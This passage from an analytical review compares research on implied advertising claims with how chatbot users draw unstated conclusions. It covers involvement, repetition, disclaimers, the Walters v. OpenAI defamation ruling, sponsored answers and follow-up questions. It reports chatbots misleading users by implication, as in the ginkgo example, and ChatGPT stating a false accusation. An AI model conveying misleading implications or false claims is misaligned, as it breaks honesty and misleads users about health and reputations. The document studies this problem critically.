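The students in the advertising experiments heard commercials they had not asked for, from companies that wanted their money, and they could not reply. A woman who asks a chatbot about ginkgo has chosen the subject, may not suspect the chatbot of selling anything, and can ask "Does it work, then?" Psychologists found that some such conditions change how often people take an implied claim for a stated one, so how far the older results apply to chatbots depends partly on whether those conditions hold there too.

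### Does the reader care about the answer?

In consumer research, *involvement* means how much a message matters to someone, and so how much attention they give it. Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, found that involvement exposes people to one kind of misleading claim and protects them from another. In her first experiment, highly involved rather than less involved people completed unfinished comparisons such as "cleaner" as they read. In her second, claims with an easily overlooked qualification deceived only the less involved people. An airline might make such a claim by advertising half-price flights and adding "on selected routes" in small type.

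The ginkgo user asked the question, so she seems to belong with the involved readers. If so, she is likely to infer from the remark about people over 60, as she reads it, that ginkgo works. But people can care about a question and still skim the reply. If she skims four paragraphs for a yes or a no, she may miss a "may" as easily as Johar's less involved consumers missed a qualification. She would then make both mistakes. A hedge that opens the answer, such as "I'm not sure, but", is harder to miss.

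Experiments with AI answers can't show which group users resemble, because researchers chose most of the questions. For example, the people who judged medical answers for Kim and colleagues may have had no personal interest in them. If participants are less involved than real users, the experiments may overestimate how often people overlook a small hedge and underestimate how often they draw an unstated conclusion as they read.

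Harris, McCoy and colleagues (1987), in *An Experimental Test of the Relationship of Advertising Language*, tried to vary the reader's situation in their story about driving past advertising slogans. They told some students to imagine going shopping and others to imagine visiting a friend. Shoppers have more use for claims about products, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they remembered the slogans. Two follow-up experiments, with 39 and 35 students, found no difference either. The researchers concluded that either the situation has no effect or their version of it was too weak. The second explanation seems likely, since imagining a shopping trip gives students little reason to care about products such as cold medicine.

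### Repetition and practice

Bruno and Harris (1980), in *The effect of repetition on the discrimination of asserted and implied claims*, trained one group of people to identify implied claims in advertising and gave a control group a comparable session on something else. Both groups then heard a series of advertisements and rated claims about them. When people heard the same advertisements again two, seven and nine days later, they increasingly recognised implied claims as implied and rated them less true than asserted ones. Rating the claims may have contributed to this change, along with the repetition named in the title, because people who have already judged whether a commercial promised a winter without colds know what to listen for next time.

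Repetition can also make people believe a claim more. Johar and Roggeveen (2007), in *Changing False Beliefs from Repeated Advertising*, showed students claims about products twice, a few minutes apart, and then asked them to rate how true the claims were from 1 to 7. Some students read the assertion "Avis offers collision damage insurance." Others read that all car rental companies offer this insurance and that Avis is a car rental company. Students who had seen neither version rated the claim 4.48 on average, compared with 5.18 for those who had seen it implied and 5.77 for those who had seen it asserted. Both increases were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not. The claim felt more familiar to students who had seen it before, which accounted for the increases.

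These implied claims were stronger than most in commercials. If all car rental companies offer the insurance, Avis must offer it, so the two sentences entail the conclusion. "Many people over 60 take ginkgo" does not entail that ginkgo works, and repeating it might raise belief in ginkgo's effectiveness less. Only about 15 students rated the claims in each condition, another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

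The two findings are compatible. Someone can learn that a commercial never promised a winter without colds and still find the idea a little more plausible each time she hears it.

A chatbot user rarely gets the practice that Bruno and Harris gave their listeners, because the chatbot usually words its answer differently each time. She may still encounter the same claim repeatedly in different words, for example in several conversations and then in a search engine's summary. This repetition should make the claim more familiar without drawing her attention to whether anyone ever stated it. Marvin's players learned to interpret his wording, but they had feedback after every round.

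A user can reread a written answer, unlike a radio commercial. That should help her keep track of the wording, but judging by Harris's 1993 experiment with written advertisements, it doesn't prevent the inference.

### Warnings about implications and warnings about errors

A warning about implied claims helped Harris's students a great deal with commercials but did little for those who heard mock testimony. In a real trial, the judge would give such a warning, and Harris later wrote about judges' instructions in *The effect of jury size and judge's instructions on memory* (1978).

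Jurors don't always disregard testimony that a judge rules inadmissible. Reinard and Reynolds (1976), in *Effects of Inadmissible Testimony on Verdicts in Simulated Juries*, had 60 students read trial transcripts. Those whose transcripts contained inadmissible testimony followed by a ruling against it did not disregard the testimony. But ignoring evidence is a different task from noticing that a witness never said something. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a paper on jurors' memory and AI advice, reviews research on false details that people pick up after an event, as the witnesses did from the police chatbot. It reports that warnings can reduce the influence of such details but rarely eliminate it.

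A chatbot's *disclaimer* is a standing notice that the AI can make mistakes. Harris's warning was about the difference between what a message states and what it implies. A disclaimer warns only that some statements may be false, so it doesn't help readers with the ginkgo answer, in which every statement is true.

A notice that is the same for every answer also can't show users which answer to doubt. Suppose a disclaimer lowers agreement with right and wrong answers by the same amount, d. If a is the AI's accuracy, the earlier formula for yes-or-no questions becomes:

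change in user accuracy = d(1 − 2a)

A disclaimer that lowers agreement equally with right and wrong answers makes users less accurate whenever the AI is right more than half the time. For example, if the AI is right 90% of the time and the disclaimer lowers agreement by 5 percentage points, users' accuracy falls by 4 points. To make users more accurate, the disclaimer has to lower agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, perhaps by prompting people to check.

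Regular users may stop noticing a chatbot's disclaimer. Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, describes a "familiarity effect" found across many types of product. The more familiar people are with a product, the less likely they are to notice, read, recall or obey its warnings. The same effect seems plausible for a chatbot's disclaimer, since a daily user sees the same sentence every day.

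Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State tested something close to a disclaimer, according to a university article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one prompt from a list, and the AI replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group had to click a button to verify the answer before continuing, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had neither an icon nor a button.

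The icon alone did not lower trust. Only people who clicked a button became more sceptical, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. The button let people find out whether evidence supported that particular answer, so this result doesn't show that a more prominent disclaimer would work. Nearly half of the people who could choose whether to click did so, and they may have been more suspicious than the rest to begin with.

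Advice to check may have slightly more effect when it is part of the answer. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin examined, the ratio of checking to accepting was 23% higher after answers that suggested checking than after others. Users also challenged those answers more often, by about the same margin. As with hedges, the chatbot may have offered this advice mostly on questions where users were already doubtful.

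### Warnings in court: Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia court gave warnings much more weight in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), when it had to decide how a reasonable reader would take a false statement from ChatGPT. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he gave it. After further requests, it produced a summary that falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was untrue, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

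Under Georgia law, Walters had to show that a reader could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about him, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood it that way. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court relied on the repeated disclaimers and on Riehl's experience of what it called ChatGPT's "flat-out fictional responses". The court also considered warnings from the conversation itself. According to the think tank AEI, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not access the internet or the complaint, and that it had no information about the period when the suit began.

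The ruling is about what a reader with Riehl's knowledge should have concluded, and it is very weak evidence of what readers do conclude. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already knew about the lawsuit. Someone who had never heard of the case or of Walters might have believed the summary despite the same disclaimers. The warnings in the conversation were also much more specific than a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Like a hedge, they gave Riehl a reason to doubt this particular summary.

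The court could have decided the case without the disclaimers. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) counts three independent grounds for the decision. The other two were that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and that he had no claim to damages, because he conceded that he had suffered no actual harm. Goldman thinks the suit was too weak to offer much guidance for later ones, but notes that such suits would be pointless if disclaimers were enough to defeat them.

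The case concerned a falsehood that ChatGPT stated outright, so it also leaves open how a court would treat a false conclusion that a chatbot only implied. Advertising law is stricter about implications, but it doesn't depend on how many readers were misled either. The FTC asks whether an advertisement is likely to mislead, and does not have to show that it deceived anyone.

### What readers think the speaker wants

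People distrust advertisements even while reading them, which is why Harris told his students in 1977 to accept the commercials as true. An advertiser's motive affects an implied claim in two opposite ways. It helps a listener work out the message, because a company that sells cold pills obviously wants him to credit the pills for the winter without colds. It also gives him a reason not to believe it. A reader who sees no motive behind a chatbot's answer may be less sure that the remark about people over 60 is a recommendation, much as people inferred less from ChatGPT's messages than from an adult's in the game with coloured shapes. But if she does draw the conclusion, she has less reason to distrust it. Leaving aside people who believed the claim already:

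p(believes the claim) = p(draws the conclusion) × p(believes it | draws it)

Suppose 80% of people take an advertisement to imply a false claim and a quarter of those believe it, so 20% are misled. If only 50% take a chatbot's answer to imply the claim but 60% of those believe it, 30% are misled. In this invented example, the chatbot's answer misleads more people even though fewer see the implication.

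Some readers do attribute motives to a chatbot. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a few participants thought that the AI hedged to avoid liability. But that AI was fictional and had nothing to sell, so people may see a service that earns money from recommendations differently.

Sponsored answers would bring back the advertiser's motive, possibly without the reader's knowledge. If a supplement company had paid for the remark about people over 60, the user could discount it for that reason only after noticing the sponsorship and deciding that it mattered. A user looking for a yes or a no could easily overlook a small "sponsored" label, which resembles the inconspicuous qualifications that deceived Johar's less involved consumers. Johar and Roggeveen, drawing on earlier research, note that disclaimers and disclosures in advertising are often ineffective.

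This reasoning may understate the problem, because someone reading a magazine usually knows which pages are advertisements. A chatbot user who missed the label would read an advertiser's claim without her usual distrust of advertising. An experiment on sponsored answers should therefore ask readers whether they noticed the sponsorship as well as whether they believed the claim, to distinguish those who missed the label from those who saw it and didn't care.

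### Asking "Does it work, then?"

Unlike listeners to the Eradicold commercial, a chatbot user can ask whether the pills really prevent colds. The chatbot might answer that trials have found little benefit, which would cancel the implicature before she acted on it, but it might also answer that they do. Asking again can even lead to a false answer, as it did for Riehl, who received ChatGPT's false accusation only after he kept asking.

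Biswas and Lin's 29% figure for how often users check or challenge answers covers only replies that engaged with a checkable claim. Across all replies in the two collections, the figure is about 22%, which still excludes answers that users did not reply to.

Questioning was also concentrated in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help fell into this group more often (14.0%) than those that began with a search for information (12.4%) or a writing task (5.2%). This may be because someone whose code fails to run learns at once that the answer was wrong, while someone who takes ginkgo may never find out.

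Users who had just checked one answer were 13.6 percentage points more likely to check the next than users who had just accepted one. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the exchanges within each conversation, the gap was still 10.8 points. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences between conversations, and asking one sceptical question seems to do little to make a user ask another.

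These figures don't show how often users ask a chatbot to state what it has only implied. In the researchers' scheme, "Does it work, then?" could count as a request for confirmation or as a sign that the user had accepted the answer and moved on. A reader who concludes that ginkgo works without noticing that the answer never said so has no reason to ask, so the people who do ask may be mostly those who already had doubts.

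Even a direct denial may not fully undo an implied claim. In a second experiment by Johar and Roggeveen, with 89 students, some read a denial such as "Avis does not offer collision damage insurance" after seeing the original claim twice. The denial lowered belief from 5.53 to 4.95 among students who had seen the claim asserted, but only from 5.40 to 5.23 among those who had seen it implied. Johar and Roggeveen argue that a denial works by reminding people of the original claim, and that it does this poorly when nobody stated the claim. In a third experiment, they put the brand's logo on both the implied claim and its denial, and belief after the denial was 4.87.

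The evidence for a difference between asserted and implied claims is thin. The first drop was significant only by a one-sided test, and a rough calculation suggests that the gap between the two drops could easily be due to chance. If the explanation is right, a chatbot should correct the user more effectively by referring back to its own words ("I mentioned that many people take ginkgo, but that doesn't show it works") than by saying only that ginkgo doesn't improve memory. A follow-up question should also help, because the user has just read the answer and needs little reminding.

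The conversation may also make the reader less sceptical. Liao and Sundar found that people judged false information from a health assistant more credible when the assistant was more conversational. They attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment. Sundar adds that an answer written for one person's question seems tailored to them.

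Each participant in their experiment submitted a single ready-made prompt, so it tested the effect of a conversational manner more than the effect of being able to hold a conversation. The AI also stated its false claims outright rather than implying them. A conversational manner might have a further effect on implied claims, because a reader who treats the chatbot more like a person may also be more likely to assume that it mentioned people over 60 for a reason.

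In the table, "tested" means an experiment has measured the effect with AI answers, and "inferred" means the expected direction comes from the older studies or general reasoning.

| Condition | Older finding | Evidence from AI answers | Expected effect on a chatbot user | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Involved readers complete comparisons, and less involved readers miss qualifications | Participants mostly judged questions that researchers chose | Draws more conclusions while reading, but may still miss a small hedge | Inferred |
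| Repetition and practice | People got better at spotting implied claims in repeated ads, but repeated claims also gained belief | Players learned an AI's wording when they had feedback | Believes a repeated claim more, with little practice at noticing that it was implied | Inferred |
| Warnings | Helped with commercials, but did little with testimony | A warning icon alone did not lower trust | Gets little protection from a standing disclaimer | Tested for false statements, inferred for implied claims |
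| Motive | Readers distrusted advertisements | A few readers thought an AI hedged to avoid liability | May draw fewer conclusions, but believes more of those she draws | Inferred |
| Sponsorship | Less involved readers missed inconspicuous qualifications | No direct evidence considered here | Could miss a small label and trust a paid claim | Inferred |
| Follow-up questions | Denials lowered belief in asserted claims, with no clear effect on implied ones | Users checked or challenged about 29% of the checkable answers they engaged with | Is misled less if she asks and gets an accurate answer | Inferred |
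| Conversational manner | Not varied | Made false health claims more credible | Believes more of what the chatbot conveys | Tested for false statements, inferred for implied claims |
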